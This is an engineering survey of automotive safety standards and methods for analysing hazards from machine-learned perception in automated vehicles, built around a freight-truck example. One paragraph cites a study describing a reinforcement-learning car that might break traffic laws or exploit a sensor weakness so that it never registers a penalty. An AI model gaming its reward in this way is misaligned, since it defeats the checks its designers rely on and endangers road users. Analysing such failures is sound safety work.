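In *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), researchers at TU Braunschweig and companies including MAN, Mercedes-Benz and Infineon argue for a hazard analysis based on behaviour. They think current research and standards separate "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" problems too strictly.

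Supporters of keeping AI errors out of the HARA argue that much of what people call AI risk comes from the open world. Developers can't foresee every situation a vehicle will meet in its lifetime, other road users are unpredictable, and sensors have noise and blind spots. These problems would also affect a system built entirely from hand-written rules, which would still need a careful description of the conditions it will face.

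Nolte and colleagues regard a narrower set of problems as specific to AI. Some concern the dataset's labels, the balance between its classes, and whether it covers the expected inputs. Others come from the model, which can have so many parameters that engineers can't follow how it reaches an answer. A slight change in the input can also change the output a great deal.

If nobody considered unlit rural roads when developing the freight truck, that is an open-world omission, which a programmer writing detection rules for daylight could also have made. If the developers considered those roads but collected too few images of them, the problem is in the dataset.

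Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-shaped process in which each design step has a matching test. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world also breaks it.

A separate category for AI would also require a definition of AI, which an analysis of behaviour doesn't need. Nolte and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's definition as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex rule-based system. They prefer the one in ISO/PAS 8800, under which an AI model draws inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge. That covers trained models and some older expert systems, but not software that only follows preset rules.

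They therefore propose that analysts assess hazards and risks at the level of behaviour and leave open what kind of insufficiency causes them. Engineers can then use the failure models of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to search for causes.

Nolte and colleagues also want to change the HARA itself. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of malfunctioning behaviour, but they want one analysis to serve all three standards. They would start from laws, standards and public expectations, and use these to define the ODD, the behaviour required in it and the abilities the vehicle needs. They call their approach a starting point that needs further research.

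### A pedestrian between parked cars

Nolte and colleagues illustrate the method with an automated vehicle driving past a row of parked vehicles. A pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into its path. The ODD consists of straight city streets with one lane in each direction and parking alongside. The vehicle must obey the traffic code and pose less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions.

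The hazard analysis covers only the vehicle's behaviour. The hazard is potential injury to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to slow down in time, and the hazardous event is the collision. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. These steps are the same whether the driving software is trained or hand-written.

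A SOTIF analysis then looks for the cause. The vehicle can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because its specification doesn't mention hidden areas that might contain them. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Developers can reduce the risk by including hidden areas in the vehicle's model of its surroundings and by requiring the vehicle to respond to hidden road users.

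The AI-specific analysis comes last. If trained models handle perception and decisions, the same omission means that the developers defined the models' inputs too narrowly. The dataset must therefore contain labelled examples of hidden areas.

The example connects a safety goal to a label in the training data, but it is an easy case because the cause is a gap in the specification, which a careful reviewer could find and which would also affect hand-written software. A detector that misses one visible pedestrian in ten at dusk would be a harder test, since the specification might mention both dusk and pedestrians and look complete. Nolte and colleagues don't need risk ratings to show how the analyses connect, and they leave them out, so the example can't show whether the cause of a behaviour ever affects its rating.

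### From insufficiency to harm in ISO 21448

If AI errors were kept out of the HARA, the ISO 21448 analysis would cover most of them. ISO (2022) explains in the standard's introduction that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but thinks they need their own measures.

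The standard traces harm back through a chain of causes. For the freight truck, the chain could look like this:

| Link | Meaning | Freight truck |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit in performance | The model detects stationary cars too late in the dark |
| Triggering condition | A feature of the scene that exposes the insufficiency | A stationary car on an unlit road at night |
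| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does as a result | The truck keeps its speed and brakes too late |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The truck could hit something ahead |
| Hazardous event | The hazard in a scenario where it can cause harm | The truck is 60 m from the car at 29 m/s |
| Harm | Physical injury | People in the car are injured or killed |

The driver can still prevent the harm after the hazardous event begins, for example by steering around the car.

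One condition can start more than one chain of events. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Lina Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of an automated vehicle driving behind a truck carrying plates of ice. The vehicle's sensors can't fully observe the load, so it doesn't increase its distance from the truck. Its specified evasive manoeuvre is also inadequate, so the vehicle may swerve into the path of another vehicle or roll over when the ice falls. Either weakness can also lead to the ice hitting the vehicle.

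Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies. They suggest defining it as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. ISO 21448 also borrows ISO 26262's definition of exposure, which refers to a failure mode and so doesn't fit SOTIF. ISO 21448's wording may change, since the British standards body, BSI, lists its identical edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as under review.

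### Acceptance criteria instead of ASILs

ISO 21448 doesn't assign ASILs. According to Putze and colleagues, analysts initially check only whether severity or controllability is zero, without considering exposure. If either is zero, they document the evidence. Otherwise, they have to set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable.

For the freight truck, this would avoid the dispute over whether driving on unlit highways is E3 or E4. It would also cover the truck drifting out of its lane in a traffic jam, which the HARA rated QM even though its severity and controllability are both above zero.

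ISO 21448 gives four examples of principles for setting the criterion:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- Positive risk balance requires the system to reduce risk overall, usually compared with human drivers.
- ALARP requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk of death with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

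An annex to the standard shows how to turn a criterion for harm into a limit on the vehicle's behaviour:

A = R · P(E|B) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour B. P(E|B) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody averts the harm, and P(S|C) is the probability that the harm is as severe as the criterion specifies.

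Suppose the freight company accepts one critical or fatal injury from unintended braking per 100 million hours. A car is following closely in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 10% of the collisions cause such an injury. These illustrative figures lie on the boundaries of E4, C2 and S3. The highest acceptable rate of unintended braking is then:

R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

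The limit is one such event per 100,000 hours, a numerical target that an ASIL does not give software developers. If these events occur independently and at a constant rate, the company needs about 300,000 hours without one (−ln(1 − 0.95) / 10⁻⁵) to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Waiting to see whether injuries occur would take about 300 million hours.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. Several behaviours can lead to the same harm, so their contributions have to be added together. Each probability should also depend on all the earlier steps, not just the previous one. And the probabilities depend on the system itself, because a vehicle that prefers highways will follow trucks more often. They propose an upper limit that adds up every known combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that leads to harm H:

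P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

Suppose the freight truck has a 5% chance of meeting a deep bridge shadow in any hour and brakes for one shadow in 1,000. It has a 50% chance of meeting an overhead sign and brakes for one sign in 100,000. If the last two probabilities multiply to 0.001 in both cases, shadows contribute 5 × 10⁻⁸ and signs 5 × 10⁻⁹. Shadows therefore contribute ten times as much risk, even though the truck is ten times less likely to meet one. The limit assumes that all harm comes from combinations the analysts have identified, so its accuracy depends on how complete their list of triggers is.

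Companies don't have to do these calculations, because ISO 21448 also permits purely qualitative criteria. Putze and colleagues think its simplified ratings could be seen as a step back from the ASIL table, and they found no explanation in the standard for omitting exposure. Moving AI errors from the HARA to SOTIF could therefore give them a more precise target or a vaguer one, depending on the criteria the company chooses.

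### How many missed detections make a hazard

A single wrong output from a model is usually harmless, which is another reason not to call it a hazard. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, propose STEAM, an error model for SOTIF that describes errors as sequences over time. They first work out which behaviour is dangerous, regardless of its cause, and then which sequences of errors could produce it.

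In their example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. It normally brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops 5 m short of it. If the braking stops temporarily, the car must then brake harder, up to a maximum of 8 m/s².

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
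| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The calculation so far involves no perception software. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then work backwards from the brakes to the detector, which processes ten frames per second. They conclude that missed detections can't cause a collision if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames.

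The method was tested on real automated driving software in a simulator, in a scenario where the car normally stops within 56 frames. The model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 consecutive misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The prediction was cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it wasn't braking.

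The same reasoning applies to the freight truck. At 29 m/s and ten frames per second, it travels 2.9 m per frame. If a stopped car first becomes detectable at 150 m and the truck needs 99 m to stop, the model can miss the car in the first 17 frames without causing a collision. If the model detects the car only at 60 m, it has missed it in about 31 frames.

These results support analysing the vehicle's behaviour first, because the limit on the model's errors follows from the limit on that behaviour. But severity depends on how long the error lasts, so a single HARA entry for "missed braking" may be too coarse. Analysts could split that entry by duration without mentioning the cause.

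Czarnecki and Kuwajima are less confident about triggering conditions. A detector may miss an object because of the background or noise in the image, and engineers may be unable to isolate the reason or describe it in words. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest grouping the conditions of use, for instance by weather and type of vehicle, and measuring how often dangerous error sequences occur in each group. Developers could then estimate the risk without explaining every error, provided the test data adequately cover the conditions on the road.

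### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the work on the AI model itself. It sets out a causal model of AI errors and a safety lifecycle for AI systems. Developers refine the safety requirements they receive from the vehicle level, choose a model type and system architecture, and specify the data. The dataset has its own lifecycle, from safety analysis and design to validation and maintenance. After testing the model and analysing its remaining weaknesses, the developers assemble an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI system is safe enough. Once the vehicle is in use, they collect field data and may have to retrain and reapprove the model.

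Applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so ISO doesn't set detailed requirements for an acceptable model, and each project team has to argue that its own model is acceptable.

As Nolte and colleagues point out, the lifecycle assumes that the system-level analysis is already finished. For the freight truck, the safety goal for missed braking could become a requirement to detect stationary cars at least 99 m away, or 135 m away if the truck can brake at only 3.5 m/s². The developers would then need images of cars at these distances in all the conditions the truck will meet. But if the vehicle-level analysis covers only daytime driving, nobody will ask for images taken at night.

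*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) derives a requirement of this kind for an electric motor. The white paper, from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a neural network that estimates the rotor's position in place of a physical sensor. The researchers simulated errors in the estimate, checked the motor's speed against a tolerance of 2% and 10 milliseconds, and used the results to set a limit of 3 degrees on the network's error. More than 95% of the network's estimates stayed within the limit under several kinds of disturbance, but a constant offset in the inputs could make it perform worse. The example starts from the speed tolerance and doesn't show how to derive that tolerance from a vehicle-level hazard.

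Scholz and colleagues also combine the three standards in a single model of hazardous events. They take hardware failures and systematic errors from ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions from ISO 21448. Using ISO/PAS 8800, they trace wrong outputs to weak properties of the AI model, such as poor robustness, and then to shortcomings in development, such as incomplete training data. They think hazard analysis must also include AI-specific failures, which puts them closer to those who want to widen the HARA.

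### Errors that fall between teams

The main objection to separating the analyses is that an error can go unaddressed when different teams do the work. Suppose the people labelling the truck's training images miss some parked cars in night scenes, and the model learns to ignore such cars. The functional safety team may consider this a performance limit and leave it to the SOTIF team. The SOTIF team may consider it a development mistake, and therefore a systematic fault under ISO 26262. The AI team may meet all its requirements because none of them covers parked cars at night.

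The standards also leave a gap for some functions. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness, so it doesn't cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the controller but contains no hazard analysis. The only hazard analysis left is the ISO 26262 HARA, which is limited to malfunctioning behaviour. The motor controller that Scholz and colleagues describe seems to be in the same position.

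Scholz and colleagues, who favour combining the standards, acknowledge that there is little guidance on how to do it. They warn that companies may end up with fragmented processes, duplicated documents and inconsistent safety practices.

Supporters of separate analyses answer that this can be solved by traceability, which means documenting the links from each safety goal to the requirements, data and tests that depend on it. A company can also search for causes jointly and divide them up afterwards. In Becker and colleagues' process for the highway system, functional safety and SOTIF share a system definition and a search for vehicle-level hazards, and can largely share safety goals. A single STPA can then identify causes for both. Electronic failures go to functional safety, while system limits and misuse go to SOTIF. If nobody takes responsibility for the mislabelled images, they still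 appear in the analysis as an unassigned cause.

The shared system definition has to be more detailed than ISO 26262 requires. Becker and colleagues include the sensor types and the algorithms' main functions, because a SOTIF analysis can't identify limits without these details.

Traceability is not yet fully worked out. Nolte and colleagues say no comprehensive method connects behaviour and ODD specifications to the needs of AI development. They call for shared data models and for tools that engineers can use without learning a new description language.

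Even complete records can only link conditions that someone has identified. They could show that a requirement for night driving has no test data, but not that everyone forgot about night driving. To catch such omissions, Nolte and colleagues rely on monitoring vehicles in use, reopening the analysis when an assumption proves wrong and, if necessary, grounding the fleet. That may come too late if the original analysis left out a whole type of behaviour, such as a hands-off driving function switching on outside its ODD.

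## The case for changing the HARA

Other safety researchers want to change the HARA itself, because a danger left out of it gets no safety goal. Some would add entries for the weaknesses of trained models. Others would still analyse the vehicle's behaviour but change how analysts search for hazards, or replace the ASIL with a numerical limit on harm.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 counts something as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour of the item causes it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, consider this definition too narrow for cars that use machine learning. Drivers may think the system is smarter than it is and stop monitoring the steering. ISO 26262 already requires carmakers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues think that calling this behaviour misuse may be too simple. Automation can also erode the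 skills of a driver who uses it properly, and that driver then copes worse in an emergency.

Suppose the freight truck reaches the edge of its ODD and hands control to the driver, as its developers intended. After a year of leaving the braking to the system, the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react instead of 1.55, and the truck travels 28 m farther at 29 m/s before the driver reacts. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused the system, so the danger doesn't meet the definition of a hazard.

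Salay and colleagues recommend widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle. They point out that ISO 26262 mentions a more general definition, "potential source of harm", and narrows it only for its own scope. With the wider definition, analysts could set a safety goal for handovers, and the haulage company might meet it partly by having drivers regularly brake themselves. Under the present definition, a driver's lost skill can only worsen the controllability rating of a malfunction.

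The proposal doesn't include a separate list of AI failures. Salay and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A car trained this way might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, or exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it never registers the penalty for driving too close to other cars. These failures are unusual, but they come from a fault in the reward, so they fit within ISO 26262. Faults in a training set or a network's structure lead to an incorrect output for some input, as most software faults do. Salay and colleagues therefore see no difference in how the failures of a trained component are analysed.

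That argument leaves out when the errors happen. A detector that misses one frame in ten at random may have the same error rate as a detector that misses every frame at dusk, but the second is much more likely to cause a collision. Czarnecki's later work with Kuwajima on sequences of missed frames makes this distinction without adding AI entries to the HARA.

### Five limitations of neural networks as entries

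Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner do add such entries in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They analyse a camera-based perception module in a vehicle at Level 3 or above. The module detects objects, reads traffic signs, and passes its results to the software that plans the vehicle's path. Their HARA has one row for each of five limitations of neural networks. The last column of the table below compares each row with the freight truck's hazards.

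| Limitation | Entry in the HARA | Corresponding vehicle behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions, which leads to a collision | Missed braking |
| Lack of efficiency | Slow perception delays braking or steering | Missed braking or lane departure |
| Lack of explainability | Developers can't validate or debug the model, which hides its failures | None |
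| Lack of plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as false obstacles, trigger wrong manoeuvres | Unintended braking or steering |
| Lack of robustness | Inputs crafted by an attacker cause a misclassification and unsafe behaviour | Missed or unintended braking |

The explainability row doesn't list a hazard as ISO 26262 defines one. It describes what the developers don't know, and a model that nobody can explain may still brake correctly every time. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the limitation as not directly hazardous. They rate its controllability C3 because the driver is unaware of the malfunction, but that malfunction has to be something other than the lack of explainability, such as a missed pedestrian. The row's safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. That requirement is sensible, but it could equally follow from the goal of preventing missed braking.

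*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), written by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, offers a better place for difficulty in debugging. The engineers call the known problems of deep networks "safety concerns" and place them before the functional insufficiency in ISO 21448's chain of causes. Difficulty in debugging therefore comes several steps before anything the vehicle does.

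The other four rows do end in dangerous behaviour, but their ratings are hard to compare. Pavlitska and colleagues rate false obstacles C2 because a driver can possibly regain control, but they rate crafted inputs C3 because vehicles at Level 4 and above have no driver to fall back on. These two ratings are based on different assumptions about whether the vehicle has a driver, and the choice between C2 and C3 can change the ASIL. If a false obstacle makes the vehicle brake, the driver behind may also have to react.

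Each limitation also has only one row, so a single set of ratings has to cover every speed and type of road. The lane-centring study, by contrast, rated its hazards in dozens of driving situations. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the ratings using their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. They wanted to identify which limitations deserve closer study, and the table is more useful for that than for setting an ASIL.

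Their treatment of deliberate attacks makes a stronger case for widening the analysis. Exposure measures how often a situation arises in normal driving, but an attacker can choose the situation. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine the HARA with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, which rates the impact and feasibility of an attack. They consider it easy to slip manipulated images into the training data. They consider it only moderately feasible to use a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rate both risks as high.

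The freight truck's analysis lists five hazards. The table covers out-of-distribution inputs directly. It partly covers overconfidence, because its implausible outputs include impossible objects to which a network assigns high confidence. Unbalanced data appears only as a background cause. The table has no rows for a misjudged operational state or an over-reliant driver, because these involve more than a perception module.

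### Systems-theoretic process analysis

The difficulty may lie in the method rather than in the list of entries. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) argue that established safety analysis methods poorly suit machine learning and the sensors of autonomous systems, and propose an adaptation. Other engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as specified.

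In *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, Lathi, Shanbhag and Dingli use the truck that brakes for a shadow to explain why their company, the truck's developer, combines STPA with ISO 21448. The software mistakes the shadow for an object and stops the truck in front of a closely following car. The example is hypothetical, and they don't say how often their trucks brake this way. They describe the purpose of STPA but don't publish an analysis. The steps below show what such an analysis could look like.

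Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is injury to the people in the car, and the hazard is that the truck slows too abruptly for the traffic behind.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the truck, with commands going down and information coming back. The braking software commands the brakes and receives detections from the camera model. The driver, if there is one, supervises the software and can override it. The haulage company decides where and when the truck runs and receives reports from the road.

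For each command, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Example for braking |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The truck doesn't brake for a stopped car |
| The controller gives it | The truck brakes hard for a shadow with a car close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The truck starts to brake only 60 m from a stopped car |
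| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The truck slows for a real obstacle but keeps braking after the obstacle has gone |

An unsafe action is defined partly by its context. Braking for a shadow is a nuisance on an empty road but dangerous when a car is close behind.

Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur. Every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the situation. In the shadow case, that picture contains an obstacle that doesn't exist. Perhaps the training images included few sharp shadows, no other sensor checked the detection, and the software didn't account for the car behind. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the first involves retraining the model.

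The remedies can also conflict. Suppose the developers make the freight truck wait 0.3 seconds for a second sensor to confirm an obstacle before it brakes. At 29 m/s, this adds about 9 m to the stopping distance. A truck that could otherwise barely stop in time for a stationary car detected 100 m ahead would hit it at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). An analysis that covers both unsafe actions reveals this conflict, but a team that looks only at false obstacles could miss it.

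STPA can account for all five AI-specific hazards without adding any of them to the list of hazards. Out-of-distribution inputs and unbalanced data explain why the camera model sends bad information. Overconfidence explains why nothing marks that information as unreliable. A misjudged operational state is an error in the software's process model, and over-reliance is an error in the driver's process model.

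The company is also a controller, so sending the truck out at night is a control action, and it is unsafe if the model was trained only on daytime images. A HAZOP that covers only the braking and steering functions has no obvious place for that decision, although the freight truck's problems began with it.

There is less evidence that STPA finds more vehicle-level hazards, since it added almost nothing to the HAZOP's list for lane centring. Its advantage is probably that it finds more causes. But STPA depends on analysts thinking of scenarios such as a sharp shadow, and it doesn't show which scenarios matter most. Lathi and colleagues want to quantify risk and reduce the number of unidentified dangerous scenarios. STPA gives them a way to search for those scenarios, but they need a separate method to quantify the risk.

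### Numerical limits on harm

An ASIL directs effort to the functions that need it most. One weakness, when the function depends on a trained model, is that ISO 26262 requires no safety measures for a hazardous event rated QM. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that AI components with this rating, such as those in a Level 2+ perception system, can still contribute to dangers covered by ISO 21448. They want engineers to evaluate the safety of such components despite the rating.

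The other is that an ASIL works mainly by requiring particular development methods, and some of these don't suit a trained model. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through code together, would need adapting because reviewers can't read the network's reasoning. Testing at boundary values still works because it uses only inputs and outputs. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL.

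In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues propose a version of the HARA for automated driving that sets limits on how often harm may occur. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE, Volvo and two developers of self-driving software. They consider the ordinary HARA unsuitable partly because an automated vehicle can face a vast number of situations, and its own decisions affect how often it faces them.

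Their risk norm sorts consequences into classes, such as minor injury or death, and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Analysts then define types of incident and estimate which consequences each type has. The safety goals are limits on how often each type of incident may occur. For a given class of harm, the limits have to satisfy:

f₁ · p₁ + f₂ · p₂ + … + fₙ · pₙ ≤ F

Here fᵢ is the permitted frequency of incident type i, pᵢ is the share of those incidents that cause this class of harm, and F is the maximum frequency in the norm.

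Suppose the norm for the freight truck allows one critical or fatal injury per 100 million hours, so F is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The figures below are illustrative, and a full analysis would also include pedestrians, side impacts and the other classes of harm.

| Type of incident | Permitted frequency | Share with a critical or fatal injury | Contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits a vehicle ahead at over 10 m/s | Once in 100 million hours | 30% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
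| The truck hits a vehicle ahead at 10 m/s or less | Once in 5 million hours | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A vehicle hits the trailer after needless braking | Once in 20 million hours | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | | 10 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁸ |

This resembles the calculation that ISO 21448 permits for acceptance criteria, but here the limits replace the HARA's ratings, and all incident types share one allowance. The analysts can also check that the list of incident types is complete. If they divide collisions by who is involved and by impact speed, every possible collision fits a type, even one on a road that nobody considered.

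However, a complete list of incidents doesn't make the truck safe on such a road. The developers still have to show that the truck meets each limit, which requires knowing where it will drive and how well the model performs there. Under the norm, unforeseen situations become a problem for testing instead of the hazard analysis.

A shared allowance also makes trade-offs explicit. If waiting for a second sensor halved the number of collisions with the trailer, the limit on high-speed collisions ahead could rise from 1 to about 1.8 per 100 million hours without exceeding the norm. The ASIL table can't capture this trade-off because both hazards are ASIL C on an ordinary highway. The trade-off would move risk from people behind the truck to people in front of it, and the calculation doesn't show whether that is fair.

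### A proposed limit of one failure per 10,000 hours

Work on a standard with numerical targets began in 2026. On 8 September, China Radio International (2026) reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China's national standards administration had approved the launch of an international project on automotive AI safety. Chinese and US experts jointly lead the project, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. This is the first time China has led the development of an international standard in this field.

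Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the broadcaster that the project should turn general principles into measurable criteria. He called the failure rate one of the most important measures for autonomous driving and gave a maximum of one failure per 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers would divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. The planned standard also includes several levels of diagnosis and redundancy.

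The figure is far looser than ISO 26262's targets for hardware. It is 10,000 times the failure rate allowed at ASIL D and 1,000 times the rate allowed at ASIL B and C. But the hardware targets count only random failures that could breach a safety goal, and China Radio International doesn't report what Li counts as a failure. The meaning of the limit depends almost entirely on that definition:

| Possible meaning of "failure" | What one per 10,000 hours would imply |
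|---|---|
| The model is wrong in a single frame | One wrong frame in 360 million at ten frames per second, which is probably unattainable |
| The system gives up and the truck stops safely | One stop every three years or so for a truck driven 3,000 hours a year |
| The truck brakes hard without cause | Ten times the limit calculated earlier for unintended braking |
| The truck causes a critical or fatal injury | 10,000 times the limit in the illustrative risk norm |

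For a fleet of 1,000 such trucks, the limit would allow about 300 failures a year. That could be acceptable if the failures ended in safe stops, but not if they ended in serious collisions.

Two other entries in the standards bodies' lists address similar topics. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* describes an international project that began on 2 June 2026. Its planned number marks it as a technical report, which gives information but doesn't set requirements. ISO registered a second project on 7 October 2026, for a full international standard on the general requirements of vehicle AI safety. Neither entry gives a failure rate or mentions Chinese and US leaders, so it is uncertain whether either is the project Li described.

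The October project would be Part 2 of a series numbered 8800, the same number as the existing specification. ISO (2024) lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the scope of that specification. The new scope instead refers to undesired behaviour at the vehicle level "due to AI errors". This wording treats the error as a cause and the vehicle's behaviour as the danger, so it offers little support for classifying AI errors themselves as hazards.

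### Double counting, comparability and missing data

Adding AI entries to a HARA risks counting the same danger more than once. Three of the five rows in Pavlitska and colleagues' table can end in missed braking. In an ordinary HARA, this repetition doesn't raise the ASIL, because a safety goal takes the highest rating, but it creates extra work and may lead to different ratings for the same behaviour. The effect is greater in a risk norm, where a collision that appears under two types of incident counts twice against the allowance.

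Supporters of the norm can avoid this by defining incidents that don't overlap. Supporters of AI-specific entries can avoid it by linking each entry to a vehicle-level hazard and rating only the hazard, but this turns the entries into a list of causes, which is what their opponents wanted.

Adding AI entries can also make a danger look smaller, because narrower driving situations get lower exposure ratings. If analysts split the freight truck's missed braking in daylight into separate entries for low sun, sharp shadows, road spray and so on, each entry's ASIL could drop from C to B, although the truck would be no safer. ISO 26262 requires analysts to avoid describing situations in so much detail that the ASIL becomes inappropriately low.

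Carmakers and suppliers also use ASILs as a common language. A supplier can develop a radar to ASIL B and sell it to several truck makers, who all know roughly what that level means. If every company wrote its own AI entries or risk norm, the supplier would face a different requirement from each customer. Defenders of numerical targets can reply that ASILs are less uniform than they look because they depend on judgements about drivers and roads, whereas a rate such as "one collision per 20 million hours" has a unit. But rates are comparable only if everyone counts the same events, as Li's figure shows.

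The lack of data is a more serious problem for numerical limits. Confirming Li's limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten trucks could drive in a year. A limit of one failure in 100 million hours would require 300 million hours, which would take 1,000 trucks a century. A company can therefore test Li's limit directly, but not the limits that would matter most for serious injuries.

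Retraining makes this worse. Salay and colleagues note that retraining a model, even on the same data, can produce a very different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. If the company retrains its model every few months, it may never collect enough hours on a single version.

Supporters of numerical limits can answer that the ASIL also depends on numbers nobody has measured, such as the share of drivers who would avert a collision. A risk norm makes such guesses visible, so engineers can correct them. It also lets a company combine evidence from separate parts of the system instead of waiting for collisions.

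Combining evidence from several components helps less if they tend to fail together. For high ASILs, Salay and colleagues recommend measures such as redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible error. If each recogniser misses one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the second recogniser also misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, perhaps because both training sets contain few images of unlit roads, both miss the same pedestrian once in 200 cases. The company would have to test the two recognisers together on such roads to find out which figure is closer to the actual rate.

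## How much performance falls outside the training data, and what unbalanced data hides

A trained model can fail more often in the dark, but the freight truck's exposure rating for unlit highways is based only on how many hours it drives there. This omission becomes more serious as the model's failure rate at night rises above its daytime rate.

### A random fault and a weakness at night

Let q be the share of operating time that the truck spends driving at night, and let F be a failure to brake. The chance that an hour of operation is at night and includes a failure is:

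P(F and night) = q · P(F | night)

The last term, P(F | night), is the chance of a failure in an hour of night driving. A camera connector is as likely to come loose at noon as at midnight, so for the connector this term equals the overall failure rate, P(F), and the risk is P(F) multiplied by the share of night driving, q. For a model trained on daytime images, darkness itself causes failures, so P(F | night) can be many times P(F). The exposure rating reflects q but not P(F | night).

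Suppose the company tolerates one failure to brake at night per million hours of operation, and a tenth of those hours are at night. The connector and the model each fail ten times per million hours.

| | Loose connector | Model that fails only at night |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million hours of operation | 10 | 10 |
| Failures among these that happen at night | 1 | 10 |
| Failures per million hours of night driving | 10 | 100 |
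| Result | Meets the limit | Exceeds it tenfold |

The exposure rating is correct in both columns, since the truck spends a tenth of its time in the dark. The mistake is to combine it with a failure rate averaged over day and night. If the company instead allowed ten failures per million hours of night driving, and tested the model at night, the model would have to meet the same limit as the connector. This supports the engineers who would leave AI errors out of the HARA. If the analysts have listed night driving as a separate situation, a requirement written for it solves the problem without a new entry.

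*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that ISO 21448 distinguishes between meeting a triggering condition and being in a scenario where the hazard can cause harm. The two are generally not independent, so under the standard analysts have to account for the connection before they use exposure to argue that a risk is low. The ASIL table has no column for this correction. Darkness, for instance, makes the model more likely to miss a stopped car and also gives the driver less time to notice it.

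### Detectors trained by day and tested at night

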